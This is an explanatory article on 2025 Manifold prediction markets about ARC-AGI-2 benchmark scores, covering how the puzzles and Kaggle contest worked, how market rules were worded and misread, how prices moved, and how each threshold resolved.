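# Manifold markets on ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2025: what they asked, how prices moved and how they resolved

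## What was being measured, and how does a Manifold market work?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it on 24 March 2025 as the successor to the benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. People can solve the puzzles without special training, but the AI systems of early 2025 solved almost none. Manifold is a website where anyone can pose a question about the future and other users bet play money on the answer. During 2025, its users bet on how well AI would score on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of the year.

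Those users had some reason to expect fast progress, because scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen sharply within months after years of slow progress. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores on the old benchmark stayed around 34% until early 2024. By the end of that year, the top entry in the foundation's prize contest had reached 55.5%, and a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had reached 76%, or 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept the format, wrote harder puzzles and removed those that a brute-force search through possible programs could solve.

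### The puzzles and the scoring rule

Each puzzle, or task, starts with pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The tasks require no language, and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting, shape and containment.

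In one public task, the grid contains small coloured rectangles with holes in them, and the solver must give each shape elsewhere in the grid the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that has its shape. AI systems of the time could often find a single global rule, but they did badly when several rules interacted or when a symbol's meaning was defined only within the task.

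A solver gets two attempts at each test grid. ARC Prize (2025) explained in its launch post that the second attempt is meant to resolve ambiguity about what the designer intended in some tasks. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a third-party tracker page, the answer must match the output grid exactly, so a nearly correct grid gets no credit. Each hidden test set has 120 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point, and a score of 50% means roughly 60 tasks solved.

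### Why the human score is both 60% and 100%

To find out which puzzles people could do, the foundation brought members of the public into a conference room in San Diego and sat them at computers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the scale as 400 people and 1,417 candidate tasks, with about nine or ten people trying each task. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for every task they solved. The foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. (Strictly, they had to solve at least one of its test grids, and about a third of the tasks tested had more than one.)

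The 100% figure follows from that selection rule. The foundation removed every task that fewer than two people had solved, so the participants as a group solved everything left in the test sets. The 60% figure is the average for individual participants. If ten people each solve six puzzles out of ten, but not the same six, the average score is 60%, and the group may well have solved all ten.

The 60% figure is one of several averages. Chollet and colleagues also report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and 75% when the results are grouped by task. A patient person could score higher than any of these averages. Participants had a fixed session and a bonus for each success, so they did best by giving up on slow puzzles. One user who commented on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* (the "50% market" from here on) had tried several of the public puzzles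 and reported a score above 90%.

The choice of human baseline could matter for a bet. Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* (2025) set the bar for AI at half the human level. Its creator then settled on 60% as the human level, which made the bar 30%. A human level of 100% would have made it 50%.

### Scores at launch

On release day, "pure" language models, which answer directly without a long stretch of intermediate reasoning, scored 0%. Reasoning systems, which do work through such a stretch first, managed low single digits. These are the starting scores that ARC Prize published:

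| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute (OpenAI) | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| ARChitects (winner of the 2024 contest) | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o1-pro (OpenAI) | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o3-mini, high setting (OpenAI) | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, pure language model) | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

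The differences between scores in the ARC-AGI-2 column mean very little. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, and their own list from mid-May has o3-mini at 3.0%, up from zero in March. The drop from the old benchmark to the new one is much more informative, since a system that solved three quarters of the old tasks solved about one in 25 of the new ones.

In the launch post, the foundation also guessed that o3 with very high compute, at thousands of dollars per task, might reach 15% to 20%. Anyone who bet in March on a score of 50% was betting on at least two and a half times the top of that range.

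### Two ways to get a score

A system could earn an ARC-AGI-2 score by two routes, and the spending limits on them differed by a factor of 200.

The cheap way to get a score was to enter ARC Prize 2025, a competition on the machine-learning site Kaggle that ran from 26 March to 3 November (the "Kaggle contest"). Teams submitted code, and Kaggle ran it on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors for at most 12 hours with no internet connection. The foundation valued that much computing at about $50. Without a connection, an entry could not call GPT, Claude or any other model that runs on a company's servers, so teams had to use models they could load into the sandbox. They had to open-source their code before learning their official final score.

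Sources give different figures for the budget per task. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe it as $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 each. Chollet and colleagues describe a single run as covering 240 tasks, which would halve the figure to $0.21, close to the $0.20 per task that the foundation later reported for the winning entry. ARC Prize's archived contest rules give about $2.50 per task as the efficiency needed for the largest prize, which does not fit the other figures. Whichever figure is right, the hardware and the 12-hour limit constrained every entrant.

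The expensive route was the verified leaderboard, the foundation's public table of scores, which did not count towards contest prizes. The foundation itself tests commercial models for the leaderboard through their paid interfaces. ARC Prize's current testing policy caps a run at $10,000, or about $83 per task, though few systems need that much. In its results post of 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best verified commercial model cost $2.20 per task. The best refinement system (software that has an existing model propose, check and revise answers repeatedly) cost about $30 per task, some 70 times the contest's $0.42.

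Both routes relied on hidden tasks, divided into two sets of 120. The foundation used the semi-private set for the verified leaderboard and the contest's running standings. Testing a commercial model means sending it the tasks. The foundation requires providers not to retain them, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge some risk of leakage in *ARC Prize 2025*. The private set, which is never sent to outside companies, determined the final contest scores. Teams saw those scores only after the deadline.

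People betting on the contest could therefore watch the standings for months, but the final result would come from a different set of puzzles. The foundation had matched the sets for difficulty, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's home page, says scores on them will be within one percentage point of each other, assuming no overfitting. That seems optimistic for any single entry. If a system solves a quarter of such tasks in the long run, its score on a random set of 120 has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. That variation could decide a bet on a threshold near the leading score, but not one on a threshold 20 points away.

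The contest offered a Grand Prize of $700,000 for reaching 85% on the private set, or 102 of 120 tasks, within Kaggle's limits. If nobody reached that score, the money carried over to the following year. The contest also guaranteed a prize for the highest scores. The 50% market's rules seem at first sight to get the amount wrong, because they refer to the submission that receives the "Top Score Prize ($75k)", while the foundation's results list $25,000 for first place.

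The launch post, which the market's rules link to, announced $75,000 for top scores and $50,000 for research papers, but the archived contest rules list $50,000 for top scores and $75,000 for papers. Either the launch post swapped the amounts by mistake or the foundation changed them afterwards; the total was $125,000 both times. The $50,000 for top scores went to five teams, with $25,000 for first place, $10,000 for second and $5,000 for each of the other three. The announced $75,000 was also a pool, so no single team was due to collect all of it. The discrepancy does not affect the bet, since the highest private score wins first place under either version.

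### Shares, prices and orders on Manifold

Manifold users bet with mana (Ṁ), a play currency they cannot turn into cash. New users start with Ṁ1,000. On a yes-or-no question, users buy YES or NO shares. When the question resolves, each share on the correct side pays Ṁ1 and the rest pay nothing.

Because the payout is fixed, the price of a YES share can be read as a probability. Someone who puts the chance of YES at 30% gains on average by buying YES at any price below Ṁ0.30, or NO at any price below Ṁ0.70, and each purchase moves the price toward that person's estimate. When Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, an earlier copy of the 50% market with a slightly different title, displayed "17% chance", a YES share cost about Ṁ0.17 and a NO share about Ṁ0.83.

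A trader on Manifold trades with either an automated market maker or another user. The market maker is a program that sells shares out of a pool of mana and raises the price as people buy. If the pool is small, a large purchase moves the price against the buyer. Other users take part by leaving limit orders, which are offers to buy at a stated price that wait until somebody takes the opposite side. According to Manifold's FAQ, the site fills a trade from limit orders first and uses the market maker for the rest.

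One trader on the 50% market opened a limit order for Ṁ5,000 of NO at 50%. At that price a NO share costs Ṁ0.50, so if other users fill the whole order it buys

5,000 / 0.50 = 10,000 shares.

If the answer is NO, those shares pay Ṁ10,000, for a profit of Ṁ5,000, and if it is YES, the trader loses the stake. The traders on the other side put up Ṁ5,000 for 10,000 YES shares, and the two stakes together cover the payout. An unfilled order like this also caps the price, because nobody can push it above 50% without first buying all the YES shares on offer at that price.

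In general, a stake of M on NO buys M / (1 − p) shares when the price of YES is p. A trader who believes the true chance of YES is q expects a profit of M(p − q) / (1 − p). With q at 20%, the order above has an expected profit of Ṁ3,000. At a price of 17%, the same Ṁ5,000 would buy only about 6,020 NO shares, for a maximum profit of about Ṁ1,020. At 5%, the maximum profit would be about Ṁ260. Correcting a price that is already low ties up a lot of mana for a small reward, so a long shot can stay somewhat overpriced for months. Manifold lends users mana against their open positions, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

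Each market page also shows the number of traders and the volume, which is the total mana traded. Volume only grows, so it can be used to put undated copies of a page in order. These markets were small. The 50% market ended with 78 traders and a volume of Ṁ62,000. Manifold advertises that its forecasts fall within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but that figure covers the whole site and is weak evidence of the accuracy of a single question with a few dozen traders.

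By default, the user who creates a question writes its resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as YES, and decides the answer with a good deal of discretion. Moderators can overturn a decision in exceptional cases, or cancel a market and return everyone's mana. Some questions carry a notice that the company resolves them itself, including Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, a companion market on score ranges. Anyone betting on ARC-AGI-2 therefore had to predict both how AI would score and how the resolver would interpret the rules.

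## What exactly did the markets ask, and what would have counted?

The 50% market grew out of a discussion under another Manifold question. In January 2025, after TechCrunch reported that Chollet was co-founding a nonprofit to build AI benchmarks, the user TimothyJohnson5c16 asked whether the new foundation could make a benchmark that was easy for people but hard for the best AIs. That question would resolve YES if the best AI result in the three months after the announcement was less than half the human level, so a YES bet was a bet against AI.

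A trader soon asked about money. ARC-AGI-1 had a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and the trader wanted to know what would happen if a system passed the line by spending more. TimothyJohnson5c16 decided to ignore any such limit, to allow a comparison with o3, which had reportedly used up to $1,000 of computing per puzzle. (An apparently pre-launch copy on Manifold already includes this ruling, so its date stamp of "2025-09-01" must mean 9 January.)

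When ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March, TimothyJohnson5c16 set the threshold at 30%, half of the human average that TechCrunch had reported. AI systems had until 24 June to reach it. If the foundation released a second benchmark in 2025, that one would get its own three months. One sufficiently hard benchmark was enough for YES, so the market couldn't resolve NO until the end of the year. Within days of the release, a commenter reported that the foundation had corrected 8 of the 120 public tasks, and didn't know whether it would correct any hidden ones.

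On launch day, the user Bayesian offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of NO, a bet that AI would reach 30% by June, at a price of 80%. At that price, the bet gained on average if AI had more than a 20% chance of doing so. Bayesian then moved the offer to 90%, where any chance above 10% was enough, admitting to being "a coward" and reasoning that three months isn't that long. But Bayesian also wrote, "it's getting to 50% by EOY idk". Another user replied that if someone made a market on that, they would bet against Bayesian at around even odds.

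Bayesian made the market, and a large NO order at 50% appeared on it as expected. But the new market depended on the winning entry in the Kaggle contest, which had a $50 limit, while the question under which the conversation had taken place allowed any AI system at any cost. That difference decided the answer, since ARC Prize reported a refinement system at 54% on the day the market resolved NO.

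### Five questions about one benchmark

Traders could bet on ARC-AGI-2 scores in at least five markets. Besides the two above, a companion to the 50% market split the possible scores into ten-point ranges, and the user AlanTuring ran a market on the contest's Grand Prize. The fifth was about a score of 70% within three months.

| Question | Line | Deadline | Eligible systems | Source of the answer |
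|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimothyJohnson5c16's benchmark question | 30% (YES if AI stays below) | 24 June 2025 | Any AI, any cost | Best published result |
| Bayesian's 50% market | 50% | Contest of 2025 | Prize-winning contest entry | Contest result |
| Companion market | Ten ranges, 0–10% to 90–100% | Contest of 2025 | Prize-winning contest entry | Contest result |
| AlanTuring's Grand Prize market | 85% | Before 1 January 2026 | Contest entries | Foundation's announcement and award |
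| 70% question | 70% | 24 June 2025 | "Any model" | None named in the title |

The questions that allowed commercial models had June deadlines for the scores, and all three questions that covered the rest of the year depended on the contest. So someone who believed a commercial model would pass 50% by December had no obvious market to bet in.

The rules of the 50% market consist of one sentence and some links. The market resolves by "the score of the submission that receives the Top Score Prize", so an entry had to reach 50% and also win the prize. A team that reached 50% but refused to publish its code would have forfeited the prize, and its score presumably would not have counted. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, ran a parallel question on the accuracy of the contest's first-prize winner. Its more detailed rules excluded disqualified entries and moved the closing date if the organisers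 postponed the deadline.

The companion market on Manifold used the same sentence and added that a score on a boundary would go to the higher range. Such a score was possible, since 60 tasks out of 120 is exactly 50%. Traders could also combine ranges to bet on a threshold, for example by buying every range from 30% upward to bet on 30% or more. No Manifold market seems to have had a threshold at exactly 25%, and traders could not create one by combining ranges, because 25% falls in the middle of the 20–30% range.

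The title of the 70% question, as shown in a list of related questions on Manifold, refers to "any model" and mentions no cost limit. On a plain reading, commercial models counted.

### Older questions about a newer test

AlanTuring's Manifold market, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, has much longer rules, which are slightly inconsistent. The opening condition requires that the foundation "publicly announces and awards any portion" of the prize before 1 January 2026. A later clause, meant for changes to the test or the threshold, accepts a binding public commitment to pay. If a team had reached 85% and the foundation had confirmed the win in December but paid in January, traders could have argued for either answer. The rules also give the prize as $1 million instead of $700,000.

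The market seems to be older than ARC-AGI-2, which launched in March 2025. In the comments, one user asked whether the closing date of 31 December 2024 was an accident, and the reply was that it was deliberate, so that people would have to predict a year ahead. Nobody would set that date after the launch, so AlanTuring must have added the description of ARC-AGI-2 later and extended trading. Earlier bets on the prize then depended on a harder test. One commenter said "that's crap!" in response to the idea that only a score on the new version would earn the money.

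An older and much larger market handled the change differently. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* had 202 traders and a volume of Ṁ370,000 in one copy, about six times the final volume of the 50% market. Its creator had promised that if the foundation changed the requirements, "the bar will remain >=85% performance". This left open which test would count, and 85% is far easier to reach on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. Later lists add "(v1, 2024 dataset)" to the title, which means the market was about ARC-AGI-1, so its prices don't show what traders expected on ARC-AGI-2.

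The same goes for a question titled "Will an LLM report >50% score on ARC in 2025?" One list showed it at 99% and the ARC-AGI-2 50% market at 16%. That gap alone doesn't prove that the tests differed, because a question about any language model should have a higher price than one about contest entries. But the question was also at 99% in a later copy on Manifold, where the ARC-AGI-2 score under discussion was 26%. A price that high makes sense only for ARC-AGI-1, on which o3-preview had already passed 75%.

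### How "top score" misled traders

The original title of the 50% market was "ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?" Bayesian's rules followed the foundation, which used "Top Score" as the name of a contest prize. Most people would take the phrase to mean the highest score by any AI.

In an early comment on the Manifold market, a trader called bens wrote that the title and description might not match. bens thought the contest's limits probably applied to the winning entry, while commercial models might score much higher. Bayesian, who created the market, thought that the two did match but added, "I could be wrong lemme see". Another user confirmed that the limits were strict. bens then asked whether the market was about entries that met those limits, "not whether ANY AI lab can get 50% under ANY conditions". Bayesian said yes, provided that they had understood the prize correctly.

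bens had already bet NO on the broader reading and had no reason to regret it. If no AI system of any kind reaches 50%, then no contest entry does either, so a NO bet that wins on the broad reading also wins on the narrow one. For a YES bettor the implication fails, because a commercial model could reach 50% and leave the bet worthless. The misreading could therefore make YES shares look more valuable than they were, but not less.

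In July 2025, a commenter made this mistake and described it in an online discussion of AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter had argued that people underestimate how fast AI goes from a modest benchmark score to a high one, and that the way to win mana was to find hard benchmarks where AI already scored above 10% and be more optimistic than the market. ARC-AGI-2 seemed the obvious candidate, so the commenter bet on it. The price then didn't move after xAI released its model Grok 4, which made the commenter suspicious enough to read the rules. Neither Grok 4 nor any frontier model that beat it would count, so the commenter sold. The bet was probably on the 50% market or its companion, because both paid out on the prize-winning entry.

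The general argument about benchmarks held up fairly well, given the 54% in December, but it was not about what a $50 contest entry could do.

Other commenters kept bringing commercial models into the discussion. When Bayesian posted an unexplained "would you look at that" under the 50% market, TimothyJohnson5c16 took it for news about OpenAI's GPT-5, and the trader Usaar33 asked what commercial models had to do with the question. On the companion market, a trader pointed to a leaderboard score of 26%, then wondered whether such submissions were eligible for the prize. After the 50% market resolved, somebody asked, perhaps as a joke, whether it might reopen for GPT-5.2.

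By then the title had become "ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?", which is much clearer, but at least Ṁ39,000 of the eventual Ṁ62,000 in trading took place under the old title. The rules never changed, and Bayesian's answer to bens stayed in the comments. On TimothyJohnson5c16's question, by contrast, the creator's rulings appear as dated updates in the rules, where a new trader would see them.

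### A prize or a leaderboard

Tying the market to the prize made sense because the contest had a fixed deadline and would produce one winning score, which the foundation had to announce because money depended on it. Nobody would have to argue about whether to accept a company's own claim. The spending limit was also part of what the foundation wanted to measure. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) called systems like o3-preview "highly inefficient" and described the contest as a way to encourage efficient, open-source ones.

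However, a contest score is a poor measure of the best that AI can do, because it depends on which teams enter and which models they can run on Kaggle's hardware. On 5 December the winning entry stood at 24%, the best verified commercial model at 37.6% and the best refinement system at 54%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 54% could still have lost a bet on the contest score.

A leaderboard question would have followed AI progress more closely, but its creator would have had to decide what counts as a model. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which had a deadline of April 2026, shows the difficulty. In February 2026 its creator ruled that the score had to come from a model "without agents", but gave a model running in Claude Code, a program for running AI agents, as an acceptable example. A day later, the creator ruled that general-purpose scaffolds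 (software wrapped around a model) were allowed, but scaffolds built specifically for ARC-AGI were not. Under that rule, the refinement system that scored 54% might well have been ineligible for a market with a 50% threshold.

The creator of another Manifold question, about which lab would first pass 50% on the successor benchmark ARC-AGI-3, worried that accepting outside scaffolds would turn the question into a race to submit one for verification. Naming the leaderboard as the authority still leaves some difficulties. *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relied on the leaderboard, but the foundation then made the scoring more generous, and its creator switched to the new rules because the original scoring data was not public. The leaderboard also includes some results marked "preview", which ARC Prize describes as unofficial and possibly based on incomplete testing.

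These problems seem manageable for a nine-month market. A rule such as "the highest score of any system on the verified leaderboard on 31 December, previews excluded" would have left little to argue about and matched what people discussed on launch day much better than the prize did.

A cost limit had also caught traders out in an earlier Manifold market on ARC-AGI-1. The user RyanGreenblatt had created *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* as a counterpart to the Grand Prize question, but one that allowed closed commercial models. When o3 passed 85%, a trader pointed out that its run had cost far too much to count. Another, who had sold a YES position after a near miss at 83%, regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

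There is no known counterpart of this kind for ARC-AGI-2 with a deadline at the end of 2025. The commenter who sold in July looked for a leaderboard market and didn't find one. A comment under the 50% market does mention an unnamed "linked market" that rose in anticipation of GPT-5, so a similar market may have existed. The closest known question is Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?*, which ignores the cost of running the model and requires either independent verification or a result that anyone can rerun. But it excludes systems that add components such as tree search to the standard model design, and its deadline is 2030.

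## How did prices move as new results were posted?

The price of YES on the 50% market fell from 38% in the spring of 2025 to 6% by the end of October. Over the same months, the best AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to above 25%. The price could fall while scores rose because many of the new records came from systems that were ineligible for the contest, and eligible teams were running out of time.

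The table below, ordered by trading volume, gives prices from stored copies of Manifold's pages. A price may be older than the copy it appears in, so the table gives most dates as "by" the day the copy was stored. Most prices for the 50% market come from the list of related questions on the companion market's page.

| Date of prices | 50% market | Other markets | Results since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
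| Spring, undated | 30%, then 38% | 70% question: 5%, then 4%; 30% question: 82% (about 13 April) | At launch: 0% for pure language models, low single digits for reasoning systems |
| By 24 May | 20% | 70% question: 1% | o3: about 3% (22 April); Claude Opus 4: 8.6% (21 May) |
| By 7 June | 21% | 70% question: 1% | – |
| By 14 July | 17–20% | 30% question: 88% | o3-pro: 4.9% (10 June); Grok 4: above 10% (July) |
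| By 13 September | 16% | Grand Prize: 8%; 30% question: 88% | GPT-5: 9.9% (7 August) |
| By 30 October | 6% | Grand Prize: 5% (undated) | Refinement system: probably 26% (September); Kaggle leader: 27.08% (undated) |

The scores for Claude Opus 4, o3-pro and GPT-5 are those listed by AI Stats, a third-party tracker.

### The largest fall came in spring

The early limit orders don't prove that the 50% market opened above 30%, though it may have. One trader offered Ṁ1,000 of NO at 60%, and someone later offered Ṁ5,000 at 50% and invited takers. The first order would have filled at once if YES had already cost more than 60%. The orders show what prices NO bettors would accept, but YES buyers may never have paid that much.

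The price rose from 30% to 38%, then dropped to 20% by 24 May, before Grok 4 or GPT-5 came out. Some of that drop needs no news to explain it, because a team with less time left has less chance of success. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely on every remaining day. If the price is p and no breakthrough comes until only a fraction f of the time is left, the new price should be

1 − (1 − p)^f.

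The contest closed on 3 November, 224 days after launch and 163 days after 24 May, so f is 0.73. Even if the 38% dates from launch day, the passage of time should have lowered it only to about 29%, which accounts for at most half of the 18-point fall.

The most likely cause of the rest is o3's low score. ARC Prize published its analysis of the released model on 22 April and reported a score of about 3%, far below its March guess of 15% to 20% with very high compute. A month later, ARC Prize still put the top AI models below 5%. Contest entries could not use o3, but its score was evidence of how hard the new puzzles were.

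Other prices fell over the same period. The 70% question fell from 4% to 1%, though it had only a month left. The older question about the ARC-AGI-1 prize fell from 21% to 7%, which suggests traders had become less optimistic about ARC in general. But with so few traders, one or two people betting NO on several questions could have produced the same pattern.

### Commercial models barely moved the 50% market

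Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% in late May, when the best previous models were below 5%. The 50% market was at 20% around then and 21% by 7 June. In July, Grok 4 became the first commercial model to score above 10%, and the market's price stayed between 17% and 20%. By mid-September, after GPT-5, it was 16%.

The price should have behaved this way under the rules, since none of these models could run inside Kaggle's sandbox. But this doesn't show that every trader had read the rules correctly. A trader who misread them could have bought YES against another trader's large NO order without moving the price.

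The price moved differently on a question that did allow commercial models, "Will an LLM report >50% score on ARC in 2025?", which apparently concerned the easier ARC-AGI-1. It was 85% in every copy up to mid-July and 99% by mid-September. Grok 4 is a plausible cause of the rise, since Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, described a leaderboard chart, apparently for ARC-AGI-1, on which the model scored around 70%.

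GPT-5 seems to have had a much larger effect on one market. "The linked market was trending above 50% in anticipation of gpt5", a trader wrote under the 50% market on Manifold, and then GPT-5 "underperformed and i got owned". Its 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 was indeed lower than Grok 4's score. The comment doesn't name the linked market, and none of the known ARC questions fits:

- The 50% market was at 17% in July and 16% in September.
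- The 70% question and the scoring window of the 30% question had both ended in June.
- The question about an LLM scoring over 50% on ARC went up.

The trader probably meant a question about the best score by any model, but this comment is the only evidence for the rise and fall.

Forecasters outside Manifold were also confused about commercial models. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) asked 23 forecasters about the contest. When the question closed in November, they gave a combined 64% to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, whose leading models could not enter, and 28% to "another organization", the correct answer. The question's wording may have encouraged the mistake, because it referred readers to the leaderboard for the result, and commercial models also appear there.

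On September 17, Kellogg noted that systems by two individuals, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, held the top two places on the leaderboard, ahead of the labs. Both were refinement systems built on Grok 4. According to ARC Prize, Berman's system evolves a solution to each puzzle in plain English, while Pang's evolves one in Python and builds a library of reusable pieces. Both test candidate solutions against the puzzle's example grids until one fits them all.

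The 26.0% score that a trader mentioned on the companion market probably came from one of these systems. It was more than two and a half times GPT-5's score, but a system built on Grok 4 was ineligible for the contest. The 50% market was at 6% by 30 October, so any boost from the September results had disappeared.

### The contest standings and the deadline

For the 50% market, the relevant scores were those of the Kaggle teams. An undated table from ARC Prize has Giotto.ai in first place with 27.08%. The ARChitects were second with 16.94%, and MindsAI was third with 15.42%. The leader was thus about nine times above the 3% that the 2024 winning system had scored at launch, but still 23 points short of the threshold. With second place ten points behind, a score of 50% would have required a leap by Giotto.ai or a surprise from another team. (NVARC later overtook Giotto.ai and won with 24%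 on the private set.)

Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect such a large jump soon. *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked for the leading contest score on 31 August. When the question closed on 1 August, the median forecast from 124 forecasters was 24%, and they gave a score above 30% less than a 9% chance.

The price of the 50% market fell less over the summer than the formula above predicts. The market had 112 days left on 14 July and 51 on 13 September. If traders' view of the contest had not changed, a price of 17% should have dropped to about 8% in that time, but the September copy shows 16%. The progress of the leading teams may have kept the price up. Few people may have been paying attention, since a price on Manifold changes only when somebody trades.

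The fall from 16% to 6% in the autumn is easier to explain. By the same formula, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to 6% by about 16 October and to 1.4% by 30 October. If the copy showing 6% dates from the second half of October, the passage of time is enough to explain the fall, and the price was probably still too high. If it dates from earlier, traders must also have lost some confidence. The formula is only a rough guide, because teams can hold back their best entry until the last few days, which would make the chance of a surprise fall more slowly.

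The closing price of 6% was similar to forecasts elsewhere. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), 17 forecasters gave about a 4% chance to a winning score of 45% or more, and a 54% chance to a score between 20% and 30%.

### Prices that nobody corrected

The 30% question shows how long a wrong price could last on Manifold. About 20 days after the launch, its price implied an 82% chance that AI would stay below 30% until 24 June. By 13 July, the price had risen to 88%. Users traded only Ṁ550 between those dates, so the rise is weak evidence of what traders in general had concluded from the new scores.

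By July the scoring window had closed, and the best known score within it was Claude Opus 4's 8.6%, so YES had effectively won. The clause about further benchmarks could delay only a NO resolution. A YES share that cost Ṁ0.88 would pay Ṁ1, a return of nearly 14%, with little risk beyond an odd decision by the creator. Yet in mid-September the price was still 88% and the volume had not changed, so nobody had placed a bet in two months.

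The companion market offered a less obvious profit. A copy from about mid-September on Manifold shows these prices for the winning score:

| Range | Price |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.2% |
| 10–20% | 4% |
| 20–30% | 23% |
| 30–40% | 33% |
| 40–50% | 14% |
| 50–60% | 9% |
| 60–70% | 7% |
| 70–80% | 6% |
| 80–90% | 1.9% |
| 90–100% | 1.6% |

Manifold displayed an expected score of 41.5%, which is the average of the ranges' midpoints weighted by their prices. The prices of the top five ranges add up to 25.5%, which implies a 25.5% probability of a score of at least 50%. On the same page, the 50% market had a price of 16%. The two probabilities should have been equal, because both markets depended on the same contest score and counted exactly 50% as reaching the threshold.

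A trader could have profited from the gap without any opinion about AI, by buying the outcome wherever it was cheaper:

1. Buy 100 YES shares on the 50% market for Ṁ16. They pay Ṁ100 if the winning score is at least 50%.
2. Buy 100 YES shares in each of the five ranges below 50% for a total of Ṁ74.20. One of these ranges pays Ṁ100 if the winning score is below 50%.

The shares cost Ṁ90.20 and pay Ṁ100 whatever happens, for a profit of Ṁ9.80, or about 11%.

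The actual profit would have been smaller, because buying in six small markets would have pushed up the price in each. Even at the listed prices, earning Ṁ98 would have tied up Ṁ902, most of a new user's starting balance, until the contest result came out. Different people resolved the two markets, so there was also a small risk that they would interpret the rule differently.

Traders who were sure the contest would fall short had a better option in the 50% market, where a NO share cost Ṁ0.84 and would pay Ṁ1, a return of 19%. But each such bet pushed the price further below 16% and widened the gap with the companion market. The people who understood the contest best may therefore have had little reason to bring the two prices together.

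The companion market's prices for very high scores suggest that its traders were not simply more optimistic. By 13 September, Manifold's Grand Prize market, which required a score of 85%, stood at 8%, while the companion market gave only 3.5% to all scores of 80% or more. A score of at least 85% cannot be more likely than a score of at least 80%, so at least one of these prices was wrong.

The Grand Prize price looks like the worse of the two. Together with the 16% on the 50% market, it implied that a team reaching 50% would have an even chance of also reaching 85%. At the time, the leading commercial models had not reached 20%. Buying NO on the Grand Prize and YES on the top two ranges would have cost Ṁ0.955 for a payout of at least Ṁ1, a return of just under 5%.

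Small markets on later deadlines had the same problem. On Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, which had 28 traders and a volume of Ṁ1,665, the prices implied a 47% chance that someone would claim the prize by the end of 2026. The same page listed two other questions about that outcome at 35% and 37%. Traders may have read the questions as covering different ARC tests, which could explain part of the gap. But the 47% also included 0.8 percentage points for a win in 2024, which had already ended.

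## How did each threshold resolve, and how good were the forecasts?

ARC Prize announced the contest results on 5 December 2025. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the private set, using about $0.20 of computing per task. Its score was less than half of what the 50% market required, and that market resolved NO the same day. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Nobody won the Grand Prize, which required 85%.

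### The winning entry

NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning system from 2024. According to Chollet and colleagues, both systems use test-time training, in which the software trains an existing model a little further on each new puzzle's example grids before answering. NVARC also generated many artificial puzzles to train on beforehand. It combined this model with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its draft answer and scores about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself.

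A trader who followed the standings might not have anticipated NVARC's result. NVARC is not in the undated top five that Chollet and colleagues posted during the contest, in which fifth place had 10.42%. It must have either more than doubled its score after that or entered late.

Giotto.ai led that table with 27.08% but is not among the five final winners, even though 6.53% was enough for fifth place. A different set of 120 puzzles could hardly lower a team's score by 20 points. More likely, Giotto.ai did not publish its code, which teams had to do before they received a private score, or was ineligible for some other reason.

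Three teams appear in both tables, and all three scored lower on the private set. The ARChitects fell from 16.94% to 16.53%, MindsAI from 15.42% to 12.64% and Guillermo Barbadillo from 11.94% to 6.53%. Some decline was expected, because a team's best result out of many attempts usually includes some luck, which doesn't carry over to new puzzles. But MindsAI's and Barbadillo's drops were well above the one percentage point the foundation had allowed for.

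### How the markets resolved

Two of the questions about 2025 have a recorded answer. For the others, the answer follows from the rules and the scores.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% market | NO | Recorded on Manifold, 5 December |
| Companion market on score ranges | 20–30% | Inferred from the winning 24.03% |
| Grand Prize before January 2026 | NO | Inferred, since nobody won the prize |
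| AI below 30% until 24 June | YES | Inferred from a best known score of 8.6% |
| 70% within three months | NO | Inferred from the same score |
| Good Judgment Open, winner's accuracy | 20–30% | Recorded by Good Judgment Open |

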